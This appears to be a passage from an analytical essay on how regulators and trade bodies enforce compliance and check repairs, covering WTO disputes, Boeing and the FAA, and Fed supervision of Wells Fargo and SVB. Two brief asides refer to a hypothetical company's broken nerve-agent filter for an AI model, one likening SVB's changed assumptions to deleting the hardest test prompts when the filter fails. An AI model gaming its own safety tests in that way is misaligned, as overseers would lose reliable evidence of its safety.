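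On 15 November 2000, two weeks after an extended deadline, Congress repealed the rules on foreign sales corporations and in the same act created a new exclusion for income earned abroad. The United States declared two days later that it had complied. The EU disagreed the same day and asked for permission to retaliate, though it let a compliance panel rule first. The panel found that the new act broke the same rules on export subsidies. It also found that the act treated imported goods worse than domestic ones, a violation that was not in the first ruling. The Appellate Body upheld these findings in January 2002.

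Arbitrators then allowed the EU to put duties of 100% on up to $4,043 million of American goods a year, over 27 times the fixed annual amount in the cotton case. The winner of a case against a prohibited subsidy may take "appropriate" countermeasures, a looser standard than the usual requirement that retaliation be equivalent to the harm.

The EU used only part of the full amount at first. It started in March 2004 with an extra duty of 5% on selected goods and raised it by one percentage point each month. Suppose an American machine maker sells $10 million of goods a month to Europe, absorbs the whole duty, and saves $800,000 a month through the tax break. In March the duty costs it $500,000, so it is still $300,000 ahead. In June, when the duty reaches 8%, it breaks even, and from July it would be better off if Congress repealed the break. Companies that faced the duty but saved little tax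 would have wanted repeal from the beginning.

The rising duty gave the government a reason to act this month instead of next, which a flat penalty would not have done. It also gave European importers time to find other suppliers. Congress repealed the exclusion in October 2004, when the duty had reached 12%. It had not done so in the two and a half years after the second adverse ruling, or when the arbitrators announced the $4 billion figure. The duties therefore probably mattered, although a large tax bill has many supporters with other reasons to pass it.

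Even this repeal was incomplete. Exporters could keep using the old exclusion in 2005 and 2006, and could use it indefinitely for certain contracts already signed. The EU suspended its duties in January 2005 but went back to the panel, which ruled in September that the United States had still not fully complied. The Appellate Body agreed in February 2006. With the duties about to return, Congress ended the exception for old contracts in May 2006.

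Each replacement law gave exporters more time. The final ruling against the first came 14 months after it passed, and the ruling against the second came after almost 16 months. But the second law was a more complete repair. The first had kept a similar tax break under a new name, while the second abolished it for most future business and left exceptions that would shrink as old contracts ran out.

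Brewster and Chilton, in *Supplying Compliance*, give the 2004 repeal as an example of Congress complying with a WTO ruling, although the last of the provisions ruled against stayed in force until 2006. They contrast it with the steel tariffs, which the president withdrew by executive order after losing a case in 2003.

### Hormone-treated beef

American farmers use growth hormones on about two-thirds of their cattle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The EU has banned imports of meat from treated animals since 1989. The EU says the ban protects consumers, while many Americans think it protects European farmers.

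WTO rules let each member decide how much health risk to accept, but a measure stricter than international standards needs a scientific basis. In August 1997 a panel ruled against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, partly because no risk assessment supported it. The EU could therefore comply by lifting the ban or by producing an assessment that justified it.

It chose the second, commissioning new studies and keeping the ban in place in the meantime. In 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on selected European food. *The European Union's Ban on Hormone-Treated Meat* (Hanrahan, 2000) put the value of the affected trade at $116 million. A Roquefort maker could therefore lose its American customers over a beef policy it had no part in making. Canada also retaliated.

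In 2003 the EU announced that it had complied. A new directive banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally while the EU sought more complete evidence. All six hormones were still banned, but the EU now offered a scientific case. It asked the United States and Canada to end their retaliation, and when they refused, it brought a complaint against each of them in November 2004. The United States told the Appellate Body that the EU had merely "re-packaged" its ban (USTR, *U.S. Oral Statement*, 2008).

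When a finding is about missing analysis, outsiders cannot judge the repair by whether the organisation changed its conduct, because an honest assessment and one written to defend the original decision might both support that decision. Someone has to examine the science, and in this case the WTO never gave a final answer. The panel thought the new directive still broke the rules, yet it told the United States and Canada either to drop their sanctions or to start another case, according to *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law. The Appellate Body reversed much of this in October 2008. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations treaty portal, it rejected the panel's findings against the new bans and its finding that the sanctions were illegal. It held that both sides had a duty to take their disagreement to a compliance panel.

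The ban and the retaliation could therefore both continue. WTO (2008) records that the EU told other members it was satisfied with the overall conclusions, even though its exporters still faced sanctions.

In January 2009 the United States made its retaliation less predictable by announcing "carousel" sanctions, which would change the list of targeted products and expose new European exporters to the duties. The two sides reached a deal in May, before the new list took effect. EUbusiness (2009) reports that the United States agreed to drop the carousel plan and keep its remaining sanctions at a reduced level before ending them. In return, the EU opened an import quota, to be expanded later, for beef raised without hormones. CAP Reform's blog post *Beef hormones dispute with the US* suggests that the 2008 ruling encouraged the United States to settle.

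The deal compensated American beef producers as a group, but not necessarily the ones who had lost sales, because it enlarged the European market only for ranchers who did not use hormones. Those who did still could not sell there. The quota was also open to other countries, and by 2016 American producers were complaining that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled much of its 45,000 tonnes. The US government took steps to bring back the retaliatory tariffs. EUbusiness' *EU, United States sign agreement on imports of hormone-free beef* describes a later agreement between the two sides on how the quota worked. The original ban was still in force, and the two sides now had to police the quota as well.

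### Whether a loser may pay instead of complying

Lawyers disagree about whether a government that loses a WTO dispute can meet its obligations by paying compensation or accepting retaliation. Schwartz and Sykes (2002) argued in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* that WTO law lets the government choose either of these instead of complying with the ruling. They treated trade agreements as contracts between politicians, who care about political support much as companies care about money. Economists call a breach of contract efficient when the party that breaks its promise gains more than the other party loses.

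Suppose keeping the hormone ban gains European governments 100 points of political support and loses the American government 60. If the EU compensates the United States for the 60 points, the EU is still 40 points better off than if it had complied, and the United States is no worse off. The law can allow this in two ways. Under a *liability rule*, the EU may break its promise without American consent, as long as it compensates the United States for the loss. Under a *property rule*, the EU must first get American consent, in exchange for compensation worth between 60 and 100 points.

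Under a property rule, judges don't have to measure the loss, but the rule works badly with many parties. The WTO had 144 members when Schwartz and Sykes wrote, and a trade concession to one member generally extends to all of them. If 30 governments had to consent, each could hold out for most of the 40-point surplus, and there might be no deal. Schwartz and Sykes think the treaty's drafters chose a liability rule for this reason.

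Schwartz and Sykes's best evidence is the limit on retaliation. In a dispute over EU banana imports, the United States argued that sanctions were meant to bring about compliance and did not need to match the damage precisely. The arbitrators accepted that purpose but refused to authorise anything punitive. A government willing to bear the retaliation can therefore continue a violation indefinitely. Schwartz and Sykes argue that governments set up formal sanctions to reduce penalties, because countries acting on their own before 1995 had begun to retaliate too harshly. They think reputation and domestic politics are the main things preventing inefficient breaches.

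Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, replied that the loser has a legal duty to comply, and that payment or retaliation only softens the effects of not complying. Under the treaty, both measures are temporary, and full implementation is preferred to either. A ruling stays on the members' agenda until they have resolved the matter. The treaty also provides that a government has no duty to withdraw a measure that harms another member without breaking any rule. This exemption would be odd if governments had no duty to withdraw measures that do break a rule.

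Schwartz and Sykes concede that the text reasonably supports this reading. But they consider "preferred" a weak word, and argue that members who wanted to make compliance mandatory would have set a higher penalty. Jackson calls this conjecture, since governments may have limited retaliation to keep an international body from becoming too powerful. He also admits that the treaty has no clause explicitly requiring obedience, unlike the UN Charter, which has one for the International Court of Justice.

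Jackson's reading of the text is more convincing. The cotton ruling also supports him, because the subsidies agreement required the United States to withdraw its prohibited subsidies "without delay", and to withdraw the actionable ones or remove their harmful effects. Paying Brazil did neither. The payments fit his view of compensation as a stopgap, since they were supposed to last only until Congress passed a new farm bill. But Schwartz and Sykes describe more accurately what governments can get away with, and the hormone ban is their strongest case. European governments faced intense opposition to lifting it, and the retaliation was small enough to tolerate.

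Jackson's policy objections apply even if the law is unclear. In an ordinary commercial contract, the company that receives the compensation is usually the one that suffered the loss. At the WTO, governments make the deal while the losses fall on traders, who may get nothing. Rich countries can afford to pay compensation instead of complying, an option poor countries often lack. The harm from breaking a food-safety rule may also be impossible to price.

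The cotton dispute raises another difficulty, even under the efficiency test. Suppose a subsidy is worth $400 million to the government that pays it, costs the complaining country $150 million, and costs growers elsewhere $350 million. The total harm is $500 million, so the breach is inefficient. But if only one country sues, the government has to pay only $150 million and will keep the subsidy. Schwartz and Sykes can answer that other injured members are free to bring their own cases. But Benin or Chad would have had to litigate for years to win the right to raise tariffs on the few American goods they import.

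The company with the broken nerve-agent filter could make the same kind of deal. A refund might satisfy the laboratories that bought its model, but most of the people a nerve agent could kill are not its customers.

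## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 door-plug failure

Boeing, the American aircraft maker, has faced pressure from prosecutors and regulators since two of its 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors suspended a fraud charge in return for money and promises. They later concluded that Boeing had broken its promises, but it still avoided a conviction. After the door-plug failure in 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited how many 737 MAX planes Boeing could build. Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to raise the limit, although for much of that time it could not have built more planes anyway.

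### The 2021 agreement and its breach

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about flight-control software involved in both crashes. The same day, the department signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing, which put the charge on hold and required prosecutors to drop it if the company kept its promises for three years.

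Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* breaks this down into $1.77 billion for the airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Boeing also agreed to run a compliance and ethics program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

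Prosecutors sometimes require a company to pay for an independent monitor, who examines its conduct and reports to the government. They did not require one for Boeing, so no outsider would check the program. According to PubKGroup, they decided against a monitor because they blamed specific individuals for the deception and did not think it was pervasive.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department's official chronology of the case, records that in May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the promised compliance program. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that Boeing had adopted procedures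 for communicating with its regulators, an area close to the original offence. But the government found that Boeing had no centralised compliance function and had not extended the program far enough into quality and manufacturing.

Boeing disputed the finding. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, called the department's move "extraordinarily aggressive" and suspected that the door-plug failure had motivated it as much as any real breach. The timing supports that suspicion, and assembling a plane badly is not in itself fraud. However, the agreement covered all of Boeing's operations, and certifying work that nobody has done also deceives the FAA.

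### How the monitor became a consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years' probation and accept an independent monitor. The Justice Department would select and oversee the monitor, with some input from Boeing on the choice. Washington Legal Foundation (2024) reports that the victims' families criticized Boeing's role in the selection. The families also questioned why anyone should trust the department to supervise a monitor when its supervision of the 2021 agreement had failed.

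Another weakness, according to an analysis on JD Supra, was that probation required Boeing to hire a monitor but not to follow the monitor's recommendations. If Boeing ignored one, prosecutors could respond, but the judge could not treat that as a violation of probation.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order*, he described independent monitoring as one of the court's priorities and objected that the deal required the parties to consider race when hiring the monitor and gave the court too small a role. The rejection eventually left Boeing with weaker oversight than the deal would have provided. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* explains that the delay lasted until the Trump administration took office and negotiated a much milder settlement.

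Fortune (2025) reported that under the May 2025 non-prosecution agreement, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the families. Boeing would also hire a compliance consultant, whom it could choose itself.

| Agreement | What happens to the charge | Outside check on Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, January 2021 | On hold for three years | None |
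| Plea deal, July 2024 (rejected) | Boeing pleads guilty | A monitor for three years; the government selects, with some say for Boeing |
| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | The department drops it | A consultant of Boeing's choice |

A consultant chosen by Boeing, who may hope for more work from the company, has a stronger reason than a monitor to be lenient, even if both read the same files and interview the same staff.

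O'Connor questioned the change at a three-hour hearing in September 2025, where relatives of the dead also spoke against the agreement, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. In his November ruling, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he observed that the department had thought Boeing's conduct justified a guilty plea and a monitor, yet now relied on "a consultant of its own choosing" to repair a dangerous culture. He agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He still dismissed the case, concluding that a judge could not refuse simply because he disagreed with the prosecutors, FlightGlobal reports.

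The families appealed and lost in March 2026. The appeals court held that the department had not misled them or failed to consult them, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review the substance of the dismissal. It also declined to consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had already ended it. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its judgment took effect on 18 June 2026. The courts could criticise the department's deal with Boeing, but they could not make the department enforce the 2021 agreement or strengthen the last one.

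### The factory audit and the 90-day plan

The Alaska Airlines plane was about two months old. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, had opened the door plug to repair damaged rivets. A photograph taken afterwards shows the plug closed, with retaining bolts missing from three visible places, according to *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

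The FAA grounded 171 planes and spent six weeks auditing the production line. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, each covering a part or process. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, failed 7 of 13. These figures come from Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), which took them from the New York Times. TipRanks, summarising the same newspaper report, adds that the FAA alleged 97 violations and that one failed check concerned the door plug. The FAA published only the types of failure (manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control) because its investigation was still open.

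Boeing first said, in a memo reported by Fortune (2024), that it would work with employees who had broken procedures to make sure they understood their instructions. The audit recorded 23 examples of employees who failed to follow processes or lacked proficiency, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). But the FAA wanted Boeing to change the system that had produced these errors.

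An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes reached a similar view in February 2024. It described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It made 31 recommendations on safety culture and on Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for spotting hazards before they cause accidents. Employees told the panel that this system should run in parallel with existing safety arrangements without disturbing them, although Boeing had promised the FAA an integrated system in a 2015 settlement. The inspector general found that violations discovered in the factory still did not feed into the system, so Boeing had built the promised structure without some of the information it needed.

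The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a corrective action plan covering both the audit and the panel's report. Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May 2024. It included simpler work instructions, more training, closer supervision of suppliers and more internal audits. Boeing also had to report the results of actions it had already completed (FAA, 2024). The remediation was partly negotiated, since the FAA gave detailed input while Boeing drafted the plan.

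FAA leaders then met Boeing weekly to go over its performance figures and held a broader review each month. The figures include employee proficiency, parts shortages, hours spent redoing work, and jobs left unfinished when a plane moves down the line. Rework and unfinished jobs matter because they make it easier to lose track of a task, such as putting bolts back after a repair. Culture is harder to measure. The Senate staff obtained a Boeing survey from the month the plan was due, in which only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure.

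### What the production limit could and could not do

The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month, a restriction similar to the one the Federal Reserve had placed on Wells Fargo's growth. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, after what Boeing and the FAA call a capstone review. Boeing had tested its system at the higher rate before the final review began, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The article describes the cap as "lifted" in 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says it still stood at 42 the following spring. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because Boeing still went through an FAA review before increasing production.

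Limiting production can cost a manufacturer far more in sales than it would pay in ordinary fines. Going from 38 planes a month to 47 means 108 more a year. If each sold for an illustrative $50 million, a company able to build them would lose $5.4 billion in annual sales by staying at the lower rate. By comparison, Fortune reported that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those connected with the door plug.

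The limit also put the burden on Boeing, which had to convince the FAA before it could increase production. If they disagreed, the limit stayed where it was. Under the 2021 agreement, by contrast, Boeing avoided prosecution immediately, and the Justice Department had to declare a breach and then be willing to go to trial. Prosecutors might hesitate to do that because a conviction could have endangered Boeing's contracts with the military and NASA. The FAA could make smaller decisions, allowing four or five more planes a month and then waiting to see how the factory handled the increase.

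It is hard to say how much repair the production limit of 38 planes a month caused. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Boeing's output in 2024 was well below that limit because of investigations and a strike that shut factories for almost eight weeks. A limit does not directly restrict production in months when the company could not have reached it, though it can still affect how managers and investors plan. Boeing replaced its senior leadership and the FAA put more inspectors in the factories, which makes the limit's effect harder to isolate. The two remedies also had different purposes, since prosecutors wanted a program against fraud and the FAA wanted better-built planes.

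Still, the new procedures do appear to constrain production. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 planes a month at its Renton factory, but its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May 2026 that the factory could not reach that rate "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing has therefore opened another line in Everett, about 40 miles to the north. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that by September slow wing production was holding back the move to 47 planes a month. The regulator was therefore again not the immediate constraint.

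### Whether the FAA could tell a good repair from a bad one

A production limit works only if the regulator can tell when the factory has improved. The inspector general's audit of October 2024 cast doubt on the FAA's ability to do so. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, when its rules required 54. But inspectors largely chose what to examine, often picked areas they already knew, and rarely visited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. They had no complete record of which processes had been checked.

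Inspectors also treated repeated failures as isolated. They classified only 3 of the 107 violations they found in inspection and testing at the 737 plant as systemic, and the FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of an isolated violation. In February 2023, for example, one inspector found five violations in the handling and storage of parts and classified all five as isolated. Boeing corrected them immediately. A year later, parts handling and storage was one of the problem areas in the FAA's special audit.

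On at least three occasions, the FAA accepted a root-cause analysis that attributed the problem to a supplier's institutional mindset, then accepted corrective actions that changed inspection procedures but did not address that mindset.

The clearest evidence of missing verification comes from the 787, Boeing's larger long-distance jet. A first article inspection is a detailed check of an early part to establish that the production process can make it correctly. If the part fails, the maker must change the process and inspect again until a part passes. The inspector general found that only one of seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and it was the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first inspection on the 534th section it had built. Boeing had raised concerns about that supplier's inspections of other parts in 2013, accepted its changes,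 and closed the matter in 2014. Boeing reworked planes it had already assembled and altered the production process, but it did not repeat the inspections on the fuselage sections or establish that the altered process worked.

The FAA agreed with all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations and listed steps it had already taken, such as posting more inspectors and monitoring Boeing's quality data. The inspector general labelled the recommendations "resolved but open", meaning the two had agreed on what to do but the FAA had not yet done it. The FAA's target dates ran from March 2025 to March 2028.

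### Giving back the power to certify planes

Every new plane needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA used to let a group of Boeing employees issue these on its behalf, but withdrew that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In August 2023, FAA managers proposed restoring it. The official who drafted the request had seen steady improvement in the planes, but the inspector general ran a regression on that official's 737 data and found that the average number of problems per inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the whole period from December 2020 to July 2023. The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the request.

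The FAA could not produce any written criteria for deciding when to return Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. The inspector general told it to set specific and measurable ones, and the FAA promised to do so by 30 September 2025. On 29 September it began a partial return, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of comparable findings from the two sets of inspectors, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

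Alternating weeks between Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors is a sensible test, and much better than one official's impression of the trend. Similar findings suggest that Boeing's inspectors catch about as much as the FAA's do, but they don't show that the planes have fewer defects, and the announcement gives no numbers for either. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. FAA managers had told the inspector general that Boeing employees face the most pressure at this final inspection, because delivery depends on it, and the trial could not show how they would handle that pressure once the comparison ended.

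By late November 2026, the FAA had added the 737 to Boeing's production certificate for Everett. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the agency was still finishing an audit that Boeing must pass before it can deliver planes from the new line. Boeing hopes to reach 52 planes a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. The FAA does not expect to finish upgrading the software its inspectors need to spot repeat violations until September 2027.

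## Banks under supervisory orders: Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also supervises banks and the companies that own them. It can restrict a bank's business until the bank fixes its problems, much as the FAA limited Boeing's production. It barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its 2017 size for more than seven years, until it was satisfied with the bank's reforms. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), supervisors identified serious weaknesses 16 months before the bank collapsed in March 2023, but never went beyond private warnings and lower ratings.

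### From a private finding to a public order

The Fed assigns a permanent team to each large bank. When the team finds a problem, it usually issues a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is more serious. The Fed inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and Soundness Findings* (2026) describes what happens next. The finding comes with a deadline, and the bank replies with a plan, fixes the problem and submits evidence. Supervisors then test the fix themselves or rely on the bank's internal audit department, which checks the rest of the bank. A bank that needs more time must explain why and propose new dates with interim milestones.

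If the bank does not fix a serious problem, supervisors can lower its rating or take enforcement action. An informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding, normally stays private. A consent order is public and legally binding, and the bank agrees to it without a trial. Findings and ratings are confidential, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains, so depositors and investors cannot add pressure until an order becomes public.

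Supervisors cause some of the delay. The inspector general examined 15 findings at 13 large banks, and six of the findings came from annual reviews that compared several banks. Supervisors closed five of those six several months after the bank had submitted its evidence, because they waited for the next annual review. A count of open findings can therefore include failures that banks have already fixed.

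### Wells Fargo's seven years under the cap

Wells Fargo employees had created millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The Federal Reserve announced in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that it would restrict the bank's growth until the bank improved its governance and controls, and that the bank would replace four directors. The order capped the bank's total assets at their end-of-2017 level, which Schroeder and Anand (2025) put at $1.95 trillion in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*. The Fed had never imposed such a cap before.

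Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements and would submit its plans within 60 days. According to Paul Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018), outside experts would review the improvements by 30 September 2018, after the bank had adopted and carried out the plans. The cap would stay until the Fed was satisfied with that review. A second outside review would follow once the reforms had become part of the bank's normal business. Unlike Boeing, which could choose its own consultant, Wells Fargo needed the Fed to accept its reviewers.

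The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, six years and eight months after the first review was due. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had considered the outside assessments and made its own. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, by which time the bank had completed both outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026). Other regulators had issued their own orders over the sales scandal. Schroeder (2026) reports in *La Fed met fin à la mesure d'exécution imposée à Wells Fargo* that the Fed's 2026 decision removed the last of the extra oversight brought by the scandal.

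By lifting the cap first, the Fed could reward the bank for most of the work while keeping the order open. But the bank then faced much less pressure during the final nine months, when it still had to show that the reforms would last. The Fed's announcements describe the improvements only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the final tests were. In a letter about the bank, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee listed penalties for other failures, including a $35 million fine for not acting in the best interest of investment clients.

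### What delay costs

The cost of the cap depends on how fast Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown, which nobody can observe, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Write *A* for the bank's assets when the cap began, *g* for the yearly growth it would have had, and *r* for its yearly profit per dollar of assets. The profit lost in year *t* is then

*rA*[(1 + *g*)^*t* − 1].

Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's $1.95 trillion of assets would have grown 4% a year without the cap, and that it earns a 1% profit on assets. The cap then costs it $0.8 billion in the first year and $6.2 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $24 billion over seven years. With 2% growth, the total is about $11 billion. The true cost may be lower still, because a capped bank can swap less profitable assets for more profitable ones or earn more from fees.

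A single $24 billion fine would have cost the bank as much, but after paying it, the bank would have saved nothing by finishing its remediation sooner. The cap worked more like the EU's rising duties on American goods, because each additional year cost the bank more than the last.

Wells Fargo still took more than seven years. A bank losing billions a year had a strong financial reason to hurry, so the delay suggests that the repairs were hard to make or hard to prove. The early years are weaker evidence of this because the cap cost the bank little at first.

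With Citigroup, regulators relied on fines. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million over weak risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC and the Fed also ordered repairs, and in July 2024 they fined the company another $136 million because it had made too little progress. The OCC had reserved the power to restrict the bank's business if it moved too slowly, but instead it imposed a fine and required a plan showing that the bank was putting enough resources into the work. Spread over the 45 months since the original orders, the second fine comes to about $3 million a month. By comparison, the cap on Wells Fargo costs $65 million a month even in its first year, in the calculation that assumes 4% growth.

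### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Federal insurance did not cover most of its deposits, and the bank had put much of the money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next morning.

It then had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, three times the average for its peers, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Twelve of them required immediate attention. The Federal Reserve listed them all in its review of the failure, and they can be grouped by subject:

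| Subject | Open findings | Oldest opened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) | 6 | November 2021 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | August 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Vendors and other third parties | 2 | February 2021 |
| Sanctions and money-laundering compliance | 2 | June 2022 |
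| Interest-rate modelling | 1 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

Ten of the 31 findings were less than six months old, so the bank had had little time to deal with them. The Fed's press release overstated the problem by calling all 31 "unaddressed", since the bank had partly fixed some of them.

The six liquidity findings came closest to predicting the collapse. One concerned the bank's stress test, which estimates how much cash a bank would need if depositors withdrew their money in a crisis. Examiners thought the test was too mild, and the bank fixed this by building a new one. At the end of August 2022, the new test showed that in a crisis the bank would be short by roughly $18 billion over 30 days.

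In October management changed the test's assumptions, which cut the estimated 30-day need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* does not establish why, but it says that changing assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. In April the bank had also begun assuming that depositors would leave their money in for longer, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing the risk. The invented chemistry company would be doing the same if it built a better test for its nerve-agent filter and deleted the hardest prompts when the filter failed.

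The bank also raised cash in ways such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks against collateral. Supervisors knew about the new assumptions and planned to examine them in the 2023 annual review. They had preliminarily judged the stress test to be below standard, but the bank failed before they could finalise that judgement.

Another liquidity finding was that the bank had based its emergency funding plan on unrealistic assumptions and had not tested it enough. Sixteen months later, the bank had only partly fixed the plan. When the run began, it had pledged little collateral to the Fed's emergency lending facility, had never run a test transaction there, and could not move its securities there quickly. According to the Fed's review, better preparation might not have saved the bank, but the lack of it may have sped up its failure.

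### Why supervisors did not force the repairs

In May 2022 supervisors told SVB that its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective, and gave it 90 days to respond. They could also have restricted its risk-taking, or required an outside review, while it fixed these problems. They lowered its ratings in August and began to write a memorandum of understanding. Seven months later the memorandum was still a draft, partly because officials were considering whether to add to it after upcoming examinations.

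A new team of supervisors had taken over in 2021, after SVB's growth moved it into the Fed's program for large banks. The previous team had rated the bank satisfactory that May, and the new one was reluctant to reverse the rating within months. The bank's financial results also looked strong. Supervisors sometimes gave it credit for progress when they should have looked at what was still missing. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, which broke a Fed rule, but supervisors did not cite the violation because the bank was trying to hire one.

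Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 they warned SVB to expect a memorandum on its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. No written policy required this caution, and staff had an obvious interest in explaining their own slowness. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog wrote that the review's most interesting conclusions were also its most nebulous, starting with the one about this change in supervisory policy, though the dropped memorandum is a specific example of the change.

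Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners had come to act like management consultants and needed to concentrate on the core financial risks. It added that tougher supervision alone would not achieve this. The open findings give the argument some support, since 13 were on technology and data and only one was on interest rates.

### New limits on findings and checks

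The Fed has since moved in the direction the testimony recommended. Fortune (2025) reported on an October 2025 memo telling examiners to focus on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and documentation. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows examiners to issue a safety-and-soundness finding only if a problem has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. Examiners can raise lesser problems only as observations, which do not bind the bank. They will usually also treat a problem as an observation if the bank finds it and promptly starts a reasonable repair.

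Examiners must also describe each problem in plain language and say what the bank would look like once the problem is fixed. This could help banks fix problems faster, just as clearer orders from the Inter-American Court led to faster compliance.

The changes to verification are more worrying. Under them, if a bank's internal audit department is effective and has validated a repair, examiners should assess its work but not repeat it. They should close the finding promptly, without testing whether the repair lasts, and issue a new one if the problem returns. The Wells Fargo order, by contrast, had required a second review after the reforms had become routine.

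The Fed has also applied the new standard to old findings. At the end of 2025, banks with at least $100 billion in assets had 457 open findings. In February 2026 the Fed began reviewing all outstanding safety-and-soundness findings, closing those that banks had repaired and closing or downgrading others that did not meet the new standard. Any fall in the total during 2026 will therefore partly reflect the change in standard.

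The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted similar limits in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement Activities* (2026) explains that the OCC also revised its enforcement manual and may now end an action once a bank has reached "substantial compliance". An order can therefore be closed before the bank has done everything it requires.

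Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the changes to Congress. She said the review of open findings had turned up many findings about procedures or documentation that did not threaten a bank's soundness, and that these had diverted attention from material risks (Bowman, 2026). Banks have limited staff to fix problems, so a long list of minor findings can delay fixes for the important ones. Relying on internal audit should also shorten the waits that the inspector general found.

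The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that the principles favour the supervised banks on balance. SVB shows why that could be dangerous. Its supervisors were already slow to act because they thought they needed more evidence, and under the new test they would have to estimate the probability and size of the harm. Their estimate would need only to be plausible, and the principles count a large outflow of cash within a short time as significant harm. But SVB's supervisors still thought its cash buffer was sufficient in August 2022, so they would have struggled to argue in November 2021 that a run was a significant possibility.

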